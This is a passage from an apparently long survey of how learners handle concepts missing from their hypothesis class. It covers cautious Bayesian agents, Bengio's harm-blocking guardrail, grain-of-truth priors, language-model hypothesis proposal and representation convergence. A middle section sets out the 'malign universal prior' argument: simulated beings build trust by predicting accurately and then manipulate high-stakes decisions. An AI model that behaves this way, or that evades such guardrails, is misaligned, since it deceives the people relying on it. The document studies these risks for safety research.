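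(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model. The same kind of patched program that makes unanimity useless gives this agent a reason to be careful.

The designers do not have to define E or even think of it, but the hypothesis class must contain the true model and a program that recognizes E. The threshold β may have to be extreme. If w(μ) is 1 percent and c_E is 1/1,000, limiting the risk to 1 percent requires a β of 99.99999 percent. Raising β protects against events that take longer programs to describe, but it also brings in more models that predict disaster for harmless actions. Cohen and Hutter do not have a practical algorithm for rich hypothesis classes.

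### Bengio's proposals

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, uses a similar set of plausible hypotheses to screen another system's actions. Its "guardrail" calculates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm under each plausible hypothesis, and blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit.

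Suppose three theories have weights of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and give an action a 0.1, 0.2 and 30 percent chance of causing harm. The weighted average is about 0.4 percent, so a guardrail that used the average with a limit of 1 percent would allow the action. The cautious guardrail would block it if the third theory counts as plausible. If the true theory is in the plausible set, the highest estimate in that set is at least the true probability of harm. With the selection rule from the imitation work, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now its prior weight.

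Bengio and colleagues propose a broader plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would produce theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the approach.

The guarantee requires the true theory to have positive prior weight, and it is strong only if that weight is large compared with α. If every theory in the set overlooks a type of harm, the highest estimate may still be far too low. The theories also need the right concept of harm. A guardrail that has learned to recognize only physical injury will not block fraud, even if it predicts the consequences accurately.

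### A grain of truth

In MIRI's published talk, Taylor suggests a condition that does not require one exact hypothesis. Let P be the prior that would be right to use and Q the prior the system actually has. For every rule f that maps inputs to labels, the grain-of-truth condition requires

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The system may put most of its weight on bad rules, but its distribution Q must give each rule at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it. If P gives tank type a probability of 40 percent and k is 10, Q must give it at least 4 percent.

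By the same reasoning as for the mixture, a system that uses Q has at most ln k more total log loss than one that uses P. The condition also limits how much a system that uses Q can underestimate a danger. For any harm that depends on which rule is right, the expected harm under P is at most k times the expected harm under Q. If the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million under Q and k is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a thousand under P.

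A universal prior can therefore predict well and still give poor protection against a single serious error. For a 1,000-bit concept, k may be as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The limit on the extra log loss is then 693 nats, which is small for a system that makes billions of predictions. But the limit on the risk is meaningless, because multiplying almost any estimated risk by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gives more than 100 percent. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a system with a grain of truth could perform well and avoid catastrophes in some settings, but described the work as unfinished.

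Taylor and colleagues also consider a system that has no explicit hypotheses but has a joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Given pictures of a US tank in sunshine and a Soviet tank under cloud, it might assign 50 percent to the answers "US, Soviet" and 50 percent to "Soviet, US". A label for one picture would then settle the other, although the system has no separate rules for tank type and brightness. The grain-of-truth condition would require the joint distribution to be a mixture of a good distribution and others.

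A full joint distribution is intractable because even 100 yes/no questions have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of answers. A practical system would need an approximation. It would also need another way to choose its questions, since it has no list of hypotheses to compare.

### No computer can run the full mixture

Sterkenburg traces the main objection back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and adding a bit to which it gives 50 percent or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin flip. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's mixture can learn every computable sequence, so it is not computable.

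The usual reply is to treat the mixture as an ideal and approximate it. Cohen and colleagues suggest using only programs that run in linear time, which makes their imitator computable in principle. This brings back a narrower realizability assumption, that a linear-time program can represent the person's policy. Different approximations may exclude different concepts, so two systems that approximate the same ideal can keep disagreeing however much data they share.

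### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for recognizing tanks, the tank-type rule might be shorter than the brightness rule. If a 500-bit program can translate one language into another, switching languages adds at most 500 bits to the length of any program and at most 347 nats to the bound on the loss. A predictor given enough correct labels will eventually overcome a bad choice of language, but it may make many errors first.

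An agent that chooses its own actions may never overcome a bias in its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a universal prior that gives a lot of weight to the hypothesis that deviating from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy brings in some reward, the agent follows it and never gets the evidence that would refute the hypothesis.

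The mentor in Cohen and Hutter's work offers a partial remedy, because it may take the action that the agent fears. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does as well as the mentor under any prior that gives some weight to the true world and the mentor's true policy, but their proof gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

### When the learner is part of the world

Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot store an exact model of everything, including itself. A learner with a universal prior has a version of this problem because its hypotheses are computable but the learner is not. A world with two Solomonoff predictors is therefore outside the hypothesis class of both. The same problem can arise when a person teaches such a system, because the person's answers may depend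 on what the system has done.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves a mathematical version of the problem by letting programs consult a "reflective oracle". This is an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. The resulting class contains agents that reason about the whole class, so they can have accurate hypotheses about one another. The result shows that the requirement is consistent, but it doesn't provide a learner that anyone could build, because no ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers exactly.

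### Hypotheses that contain agents

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a universal prior may give a lot of weight to hypotheses that contain agents who manipulate its predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument in detail:

1. The prior favours short programs, no matter how long they take to run. A short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws.
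2. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. They may work out that their universe is a simple program and that its output affects predictions made elsewhere.
3. They can learn to control the part of their universe that the program reads as its output. They first produce accurate predictions, which increase the program's weight.
4. When someone uses the prior for an important decision, they change the output to influence it.

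Xu illustrates the first step with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules can produce complex patterns. Xu guesses that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and a way to read the output might take 16 bytes, and that 10 to 1,000 bytes is a reasonable range for a universe with such beings. But a program that describes the situation of someone using the prior to make an important decision might need about a million bytes.

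The beings can also concentrate on the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that the beings can influence strongly, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. Ignoring all other universes and decisions could increase their weight by a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then switches to manipulation need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the beings it simulates plan the switch themselves and the program needs no extra instruction for it.

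Another objection is that the beings cannot know which part of their universe the program reads. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic imagines a program with 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely settings. The critic argues that intelligence would not help the beings guess the right combination out of 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸. Christiano replies that they could influence many possible outputs at once. A program that takes the data from the camera that recorded it would also need complicated instructions to find and read that camera, so the beings' signals only have to be easier to find than the camera.

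A different problem, raised in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone who uses a practical approximation, but that approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is slow. A commenter replies that influencing a method does not require simulating it exactly. One of ten experts advising a government, for example, can guess how to win its trust without simulating it. The post's author responds that the uncomputable ideal may behave very differently from any approximation, however close. The malign prior argument is therefore a more serious problem for the ideal prior than for a learner with a strict time limit.

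If such a hypothesis gains weight, the right question can remove it. *Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a predictor that gives 50 percent to the intended model and 50 percent to an adversarial simulation. The two might disagree on only a few strategically chosen cases, but the first label for one of them would rule out the simulation. The difficulty is finding such a case before the predictor makes a harmful decision. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a simpler version with a known list of predictors, of which one is good and the rest may be malicious. The learner can then look for questions on which the predictors disagree and ask a person to answer them.

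The imitation method of Cohen and colleagues also offers some protection. If the method keeps the true policy, a manipulative hypothesis can make the system ask unnecessary questions but cannot make it take an action that the person never would. But if manipulative hypotheses have 2⁴⁰ times the weight of the true policy, the threshold α has to be below about one in a trillion to keep the true policy.

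### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, relaxes realizability by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

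AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, discusses a learner that sees a sequence of bits and has no good model of the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian might treat these as fair coin flips, but if only a third of them are 1s, the truth is outside that hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow any pattern in the odd-numbered bits and still make definite predictions about the even-numbered bits, so it can include the truth.

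Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 if the next odd bit is a one and costs $1 if it is a zero. The Bayesian expects to gain 5 cents and accepts, but actually loses 30 cents on average. The infra-Bayesian agent declines because it plans for the worst case, in which the bit is always zero. It can still bet on the even bits.

If each hypothesis is a set of possibilities, the truth only has to belong to one of the sets, rather than match a hypothesis exactly. The set also has to be narrow enough to be useful. A hypothesis that allows any label for any picture is never wrong, but an agent that used only this hypothesis would have no basis for labelling a tank. A hypothesis that allows any label for dim pictures but only "Soviet tank" for bright ones is still wrong about US tanks in sunshine. The designer no longer has to model every part of the world, but at least one hypothesis has to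 leave open whatever it would otherwise get wrong.

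## Hypotheses written in ordinary language by language models

A language model, a program trained to predict text, can write hypotheses that a designer would otherwise have to supply. After reading descriptions of a few labelled photographs, it might propose "the tank is Soviet-built" as readily as "the picture is bright", even if nobody had listed tank type as a feature. People have words for most of the concepts they teach, so ordinary language seems to offer a hypothesis class that is nearly as broad as a universal prior's and that a computer can search. But the learner can use only the rules that the language model writes.

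### From examples to weighted rules

A typical system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the labelled examples and writes many possible rules, each about a sentence long.
2. The system makes each rule testable. A language model either translates the rule into a program or judges directly whether it applies to a given case.
3. The learner gives more weight to rules that fit the examples and were plausible to begin with.
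4. It looks for a new case on which the leading rules disagree, and asks the person to label it.
5. If few good rules remain, the language model revises them or writes new ones.

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, gives a formula for the weights. If C is a proposed rule and X stands for the examples, each proposal gets the weight

w(C) ∝ p(C) · p(X | C) / q(C | X).

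Here p(C) is the rule's prior weight, p(X | C) is the probability of the examples if the rule is right, and q(C | X) is the probability that the language model proposes the rule after reading the examples.

Dividing by q corrects for the language model writing some rules more often than others. Suppose it writes 100 rules for the tank photographs, of which 60 are "the picture is bright" and three are "the tank is Soviet-built". Both rules fit every label and have the same prior. A simple count would favour brightness by 20 to one. With the correction, the total weight of the 60 copies is proportional to 60/0.6 = 100 and that of the three copies to 3/0.03 = 100, so the two rules get equal weight. If the language model had never written the "Soviet-built" rule, no correction could have given it any weight.

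GPT-4 did not give users access to q, so Ellis used a shortcut, removing duplicates and weighting each remaining rule by p(C) · p(X | C). This also gives the two rules equal weight in the example. But if the shortcut removes only identical sentences, ten different wordings of the brightness rule will together outweigh a single wording of the tank-type rule.

Ellis tested the method on the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong to the same concept. The formula assumes that the examples are random members of the concept, so it favours narrow rules. The numbers up to 100 include seven powers of two and 50 even numbers. If the two rules start with equal weight, the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 therefore make "powers of two" (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as likely as "even numbers". The method closely matched people's average judgments with 50 to 100 proposed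 hypotheses, whereas the original model of the game considered more than 5,000.

A second experiment shows that ordinary language can express concepts that a hand-designed hypothesis class leaves out. Ellis compared the method with a learner whose rules combined 28 logical building blocks, chosen by the creator of the original set of concepts. Ellis then introduced two new concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". People and the language-based method both learned them quickly. The other learner could not represent either concept, because nobody had anticipated them when choosing the building blocks.

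Other researchers developed similar methods at about the same time. In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had a language model write rules in words and then turn them into programs. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) added rounds of revision and found that language models were very good at proposing rules when a separate program filtered out the bad ones.

In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) built a system that also chose its own experiments. It played a version of Zendo, a game in which players build scenes out of coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. The system kept a small set of weighted rules, used GPT-4 Turbo to revise the worst of them, and chose the experiment with the highest expected information gain. After seven experiments, it classified an average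 of 6.55 of eight test scenes correctly, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for a language model on its own.

### Whether the language model proposes the intended rule

A system can give a wrong final answer because the language model never proposed the intended rule, or because the system proposed it and then dropped it. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, measured these causes separately on 100 tasks in which a hidden rule changes one list of numbers into another, such as "order all the unique elements from largest to smallest". In each trial, GPT-4o wrote 64 rules, condensed them into eight, and turned those into programs. A language model then judged whether any of the written rules matched the official description.

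At least one of the 64 proposals matched the intended rule in 46.4 percent of trials. After the condensing step, a matching rule remained in only 34.5 percent. Poor selection therefore accounted for about 12 percentage points, but in more than half of all trials there was no correct rule to select. (Each task's first trial comes before any examples, so some failures were unavoidable. Even if every success came in the other ten trials, the rate in those would be only about 51 percent.)

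In roughly 1,000 of about 5,500 trials, a program reproduced every example even though none of the 64 proposed rules was right. The answer on a new example was correct in only about 29 percent of these trials, compared with about 96 percent when a program fitted every example and one of the rules was right. A perfect fit was therefore weak evidence that the answer on a new example would be correct when the intended rule was missing.

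A correct answer on one new case is also weak evidence that a program matches the intended rule. Parab and colleagues found that 45.4 percent of the programs that answered one new case correctly did not match the rule, as judged by a language model. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses ten new cases for each of its 1,600 puzzles. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to new grids. The best of the open-weight models tested produced 63.5 percent of the individual grids correctly, but each model solved all ten cases for fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

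In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined the rules behind correct answers to similar puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model did about as well as people when the grids were written as numbers. But for about 27 percent of its correct answers, its stated rule was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers had not intended. The figure for people was about 7 percent, although roughly 19 percent of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

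In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by each colour's number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers were arbitrary labels that people never saw. A language model can miss rules that people find obvious and propose rules that no person would consider.

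### How many proposals are enough

If each proposal independently has probability p of being the intended rule, then N proposals all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Chance that one proposal is right | Chance that 100 proposals all miss | Proposals needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

The arithmetic is the same as for random audits. An auditor can see how many cases they have checked, but nobody knows p for a concept that the language model has not yet proposed.

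Proposals from one language model usually do worse than the table suggests, because they tend to miss the same rules. Suppose that p averages 1 percent over many tasks, but is 10 percent for one task in ten and zero for the rest. A hundred proposals will almost always include the rule in the first group of tasks and never in the second, so they miss it in about 90 percent of tasks, compared with 37 percent if p were 1 percent in every task. For a given average p, more variation between tasks raises the overall chance of a miss.

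The results of Parab and colleagues seem to fit this pattern. If p had been the same in every trial, a success rate of 46.4 percent from 64 proposals would imply a p of about 1 percent, and another 64 proposals would raise the success rate to 71 percent. But the success rate had a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, which suggests that GPT-4o found some rules nearly every time and others almost never. More proposals would rarely help it find rules in the second group.

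Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, measured coverage directly, using puzzles for which they could list every valid hypothesis. They show how slowly coverage grows when a language model concentrates on a few favourites. If K favourites receive a share α of the proposals, the expected number of different valid hypotheses after N proposals is at most

K + N(1 − α).

If ten hypotheses account for 99 percent of a language model's proposals, 1,000 proposals will contain at most 20 different hypotheses on average, even if thousands are valid.

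In one of the larger tests, 160 diagrams of cause and effect fitted the data, and each model made 160 proposals. Every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was valid, but the models found only 71, 72 and 58 percent of the diagrams, respectively. Picking 160 times at random from the full list, with repeats allowed, would find about 63 percent. On smaller versions of the puzzle, with six causes or fewer, all three models found at least 99 percent.

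Coverage was worse in the hardest puzzles about genetic interactions, where GPT-5 found 48 percent of the valid formulas. Tripling the number of proposals raised one model's coverage by 1.8 percentage points and lowered that of two others by 1.4 and 9.9 points. The models also tended to propose simple formulas. In one comparison, none of the seven models found any valid formula with more than three logical operators. When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each level of complexity in turn, Grok-4 found 17 percent of the complex ones, but GPT-5's overall coverage fell. These hypotheses were diagrams and formulas, so the exact figures may not apply to rules written in words.

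Raising a language model's temperature, which makes it more likely to choose improbable words, is a common way to get more varied output. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain why this often fails. Across 14 language models, they found that the probabilities were concentrated on a few good continuations, while many other good ones were mixed in with bad ones further down the ranking. A higher temperature moves probability to both, so the output becomes less reliable before it becomes varied enough. A strict cutoff removes the bad continuations but also many good ones, and these losses multiply over the length of a text. In one example from the paper, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

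It is less clear that only a change in training can solve this. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticizes an earlier study for calling for solutions at the training stage after testing only one alternative sampling method, which nobody had shown to increase diversity.

### Good questions cannot replace a missing rule

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) describes a system that keeps a weighted set of rules written in ordinary language and measures its uncertainty by how much they disagree. If the set contains only 50 versions of the brightness rule, this measure won't reveal that other rules are missing. A version space has the same limitation.

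*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) tests how much well-chosen questions can help a learner. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed rules for sets of numbers from 0 to 100, written as short programs, and the learner could ask about up to 50 numbers. When it chose the most informative question, the learner found two hard rules, "digits sum to less than 8" in 43 questions and "remainder 5 when divided by 9" in 31. But it did not find "one less than a prime" or "twice a square minus 2" with any strategy. Chari and Pattanaik conclude that questions cannot reliably recover a rule that the language model almost never proposes.

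Informative questions even slowed the learner down on easy rules. It needed seven questions for "multiples of 4", compared with two when it asked about random numbers. Chari and Pattanaik attribute such delays to the language model's proposals. A revealing answer eliminates most of the current rules, so the model has to write programs that fit an unusual set of examples, and these tend to be invalid or overly specific.

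The weighting probably also contributed. In the run for "multiples of 4", the learner asked about 64 and 32, got "yes" both times, and became almost certain of "power of 2". Both rules predicted those answers, but the learner's formula favoured the narrower one. It treated each positive example as a random member of the concept, even though the learner had chosen the numbers itself. The learner recovered when it asked about 36, a multiple of 4 that is not a power of 2.

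*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) builds a similar trap into a word game. The hidden category might be "animal" while all the initial examples are vertebrates. A player who tests only more vertebrates will keep getting the answer "yes" and may never discover that the category is broader.

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tested the method of Piriyakulkij and colleagues with four newer models on pictures of Zendo scenes. Players could see up to 30 labelled scenes and received a counterexample after each wrong guess at the rule. Depending on the model, the method predicted 76 to 81 percent of labels correctly but found the rule in only 14 to 27 percent of games. A program whose hypothesis class was designed for the game did much better than these open-ended proposals, finding the rule in 92 percent of games. It had a specially trained vision system and a rule language that could express all but one of the 28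 hidden rules.

People found the rule in 73 percent of the six games they played but predicted only 54 percent of labels correctly. These figures are compatible because the players chose the scenes whose labels they had to predict, and someone who tests a rule where it is most doubtful should be wrong about half the time. A high rate of correct predictions may simply mean that a learner is choosing scenes whose labels it can already predict.

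### Adding rules after the others fail

A language model can also supply new hypotheses once the old ones have failed. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a system that adds new guesses and checks them against all the earlier answers. This departs from strict Bayesian updating and is a practical response to the problem of new theories that Earman raised.

*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) provides the clearest test of this approach. A program had to learn the meanings of invented words by showing scenes to a speaker and seeing which words the speaker used. It began with 32 possible meanings, each a combination of at most two features, such as "red and fast". Two of the words had meanings outside this set. One depended on earlier scenes, and the other required one of two features but not both.

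The program never learned these words on its own, but it marked them as unresolved instead of settling on a wrong meaning. Cordella and Cappelli then let a language model suggest new meanings. The program accepted a suggestion only if it fitted all the earlier scenes and also predicted the speaker's words in new scenes. The program recovered 18 percent of the difficult meanings with suggestions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 72 percent with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted no wrong meanings in either case.

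This result is encouraging because a stronger language model found more of the missing rules under equally strict checks. However, the world in this test had only 32 scenes and the speaker never made a mistake, so a few new scenes could rule out most wrong meanings. The same number of photographs would rule out far fewer rules about tanks.

### Asking the person to name the concept

A learner that asks only for labels has to come up with the intended concept without help. It could instead ask an open question, such as "What are you looking for in these pictures?" If the learner in Arbital's version of the tank task asked why its random pixels were "not tanks", the user would probably answer that the pictures contain no vehicles, and the language model could then write a rule about vehicles. Suppose the answer raises the chance that a proposal is right from 0.01 percent to 50 percent. The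 chance that ten proposals all miss the intended rule would then be about one in a thousand. Without the answer, even 100 proposals would almost always miss it.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues found in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) that large language models trained with human feedback could come close to people, or do better, at working out an ambiguous task from instructions and examples. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had language models ask people about their preferences, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). In experiments on content recommendation, moral reasoning and validating email addresses, people's answers were often more informative than labels or instructions they wrote unaided. Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated.

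Later work focuses on which question to ask. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) removes facts from a description of a user, one at a time, and trains a model to ask the question that would recover each fact. It removes the most specific facts first, so the model learns to ask questions in the reverse order, starting with a favourite genre before a particular artist. A general question is also more likely to bring up a concept the learner has not considered.

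*BED-LLM* (2025) chooses the question expected to provide the most information. With 200 simulated users, it led to better film recommendations than telling a language model to ask good questions. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the user were different kinds of language model, which made the questioner's predictions of the user's answers less accurate. But a learner that scores questions only by how well they separate its current hypotheses places no value on an answer that none of them predicts. It would have no reason to ask "Is there anything else that matters?", although that may be the only question that reveals the missing concept.

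Tests with people may also make asking questions look easier than it is. For the study in *Is That Clear?* (2026), GPT-5 wrote three questions for each of 18 decisions, and two researchers rated them to select the best. This ensured that participants saw sensible questions, but an assistant working alone would have to identify the important decisions and choose the questions itself.

The answers to open-ended questions also depend on what the person thinks to mention. In Soares's example of teaching a machine what is valuable, people asked to describe a good outcome would probably mention happiness, but not that the happy beings must have brains. The learner would still have to think of the animatronic puppets and ask about them.

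### Features named by a language model

Developers often have thousands of past judgments and no way to question the people who made them. A language model can read these judgments and suggest reasons for them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt in which the model sees two responses, one of which a person preferred, and has to propose several different principles that would explain the choice and also apply elsewhere.

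Some methods restrict the reasons for a preference to a fixed list. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses five dimensions, such as style and tone, with five options each, which allows 3,125 combinations. A preference for answers that can be read aloud in under a minute would have to be recorded as "conciseness" or left out. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts preferences into 21 categories.

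*Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses a language model to name features, then fits a weight to each one. In one dataset of ratings of AI assistants' answers, the largest positive weights among 50 features were for "includes educational content" (0.283) and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" (0.206). In a second dataset, "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" had a weight of 0.217 and "is longer and more detailed" had a weight of 0.170.

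Because these features have names, a developer can inspect them and notice a suspicious one, which is much harder to do with a neural network's internal numbers. But a weight shows only that a feature helps predict the ratings. People may have liked the longer answers because they were more accurate. If the language model has not named accuracy as a feature, length can get a positive weight because it correlates with accuracy, much as brightness stood in for tank type in the parable.

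### Whether language makes the hypothesis class open-ended

A long enough text can describe any program, so ordinary language can express every computable rule. Practical systems use short sentences, which can express far fewer rules. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of 30 words, most of them nonsense. The bar with ten patrons has about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ possible rules about which groups will fight, and more than 99 percent of those rules would need at least 66 words each.

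People rarely have such arbitrary rules in mind, but some real concepts, such as a website's policy on which posts to remove, take many pages to state. Existing systems tend to penalize or exclude long rules. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave each rule a prior weight inversely proportional to its number of words. In a guessing game about animals, the system in *From Prompts to Posteriors* filtered out bad responses by discarding every guess longer than 30 characters, a limit that allows "giraffe" but would exclude most descriptions of what a person wants.

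A short sentence can also describe more than one rule. One concept in Ellis's experiments applied to an object if it was blue and the largest in its group. Both people and the model seem to have learned to pick the largest of the blue objects instead. The phrase "the largest blue object" could describe either rule. Given a large green triangle and a small blue circle, one reader will pick the circle, while another will pick nothing because the largest object is green.

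When a system translates the phrase into a program, it must choose one reading. If every translation uses the same reading, the candidates will agree and the learner will not discover that the person meant the other reading. Writing several programs for each sentence, as Wang and colleagues did, can keep both readings among the candidates. The learner could then ask about the group with the green triangle.

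Even people who know the intended rule can disagree about whether a sentence expresses it. Four of the researchers working with Beger independently sorted 192 written rules into categories such as "intended" and "unintended", and pairs agreed on 84.8 percent of the rules on average. A language model that states the right rule may also apply it badly. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule in 40 percent of cases but produced the correct grid in only 29 percent.

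Some concepts are difficult to put into words. Ellis limited the method to abstract concepts such as "prime numbers less than 30" and left out those that depend on perception, such as "dog". An experienced observer may recognize a Soviet tank at a glance without being able to say how. Because the category has a name, a language model can still propose the rule "the tank is Soviet-built", but no short program can apply that rule to a photograph. The system needs another model to classify the photograph. If that model learned to recognize Soviet tanks from sunny photographs, it will misclassify the US tank in sunshine even though the learner has found the right rule.

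## Whether learned representations contain human concepts

To apply a rule such as "the tank is Soviet-built" to photographs, developers usually use a network already trained on a large collection of pictures or text. The network represents each input as a list of numbers, called features, and the learner only has to find a rule that uses them. If large networks tend to learn the concepts people use, the learner will usually be able to express the intended concept with these features, even if no designer thought of it.

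### Why different learners might find the same concepts

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, argues that the physical world favours certain concepts. Most of an object's details have no effect far away. To predict how a gas will push a piston, an engineer needs its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth proposes that short summaries like this capture everything relevant "far away" for much of the world, and that human concepts refer to the things summarized. If so, many kinds of learner should find roughly the same concepts. In a summary hosted by the Topos Institute, Wentworth adds that something like this must often be true for science to work the way it does.

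In a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader objects that the success of science shows only that such summaries are useful, not that each thing has a single best one. Competing scientific schools suggest that one thing often has several. A learner might summarize tanks by weight and gun and have no feature for country of origin. The reader is still optimistic, because a system that learns enough useful concepts may have the human ones among them.

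Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar claim about neural networks. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. They give three reasons:

- Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ.
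- If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express something close to it.
- Networks prefer simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly, which would lead them to the same solution.

In effect, the second reason is that realizability becomes more plausible as networks grow. The third supports convergence, but not necessarily on the intended concept, since a preference for simplicity can lead every network to the brightness rule. The first reason makes this outcome somewhat less likely, because a network that also has to recognize vehicles, weather and landscapes cannot use brightness for everything.

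Huh and colleagues work out the mathematics for an idealized world of separate events. Their learner sees observations of these events and learns to tell whether two of them occurred close together in time. Training pushes the features f(x) of any two observations towards

f(x₁) · f(x₂) = log( P(x₁ | x₂) / P(x₁) ) + constant,

where P(x₁ | x₂) is the probability of finding x₁ near x₂. If x₁ makes up 1 percent of all observations but half of those near x₂, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one caption. Captions then occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures do, so a model of captions and a model of pictures arrive at the same similarities.

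Real captions leave out details, so thousands of different pictures fit "a tank in a field". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover such cases. They also note that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to photograph. They suggest that two models may agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

### Three ways to measure agreement

Researchers use **odd-one-out choices** to compare a model with people. In an example from *VICE* (2022), a person sees a suit, a flamingo and a car and picks the two most alike, leaving the third as the odd one out. For a network, researchers compare the features of each pair and treat the object outside the most similar pair as its answer. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the THINGS collection contains 4.7 million such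 judgments by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People agree with one another only about two thirds of the time, which limits how well any model can do.

This test can miss fine distinctions. Given a Soviet tank, a US tank and a flamingo, almost any network will pick the flamingo as the odd one out, whether or not it has a feature for tank type. The result can also depend on how researchers ask about similarity. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), GPT-3's similarity ratings for pairs of objects explained less than half the variation in the human similarity structure, although its odd-one-out choices and lists of object features matched it better.

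**Nearest-neighbour overlap** measures how similarly two models represent the same n items. For each item i, let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the sets of k other items whose features are most similar to i's in the first and second model. The item's score is |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k, and the overall score is the average over all items. It is 1 if the sets always match and about k/n if they overlap only by chance.

Suppose a picture model groups tanks by light and a caption model groups them by type. The collection contains a Soviet tank in sunshine, a US tank under cloud and two cats. With k = 1, both models pair the two tanks and the two cats, so the score is 1. Then someone adds a Soviet tank under cloud and a US tank in sunshine.

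| Item | Nearest in the picture model | Nearest in the caption model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | US tank, sunny | Soviet tank, cloudy | 0 |
| US tank, cloudy | Soviet tank, cloudy | US tank, sunny | 0 |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | US tank, cloudy | Soviet tank, sunny | 0 |
| US tank, sunny | Soviet tank, sunny | US tank, cloudy | 0 |
| First cat | Second cat | Second cat | 1 |
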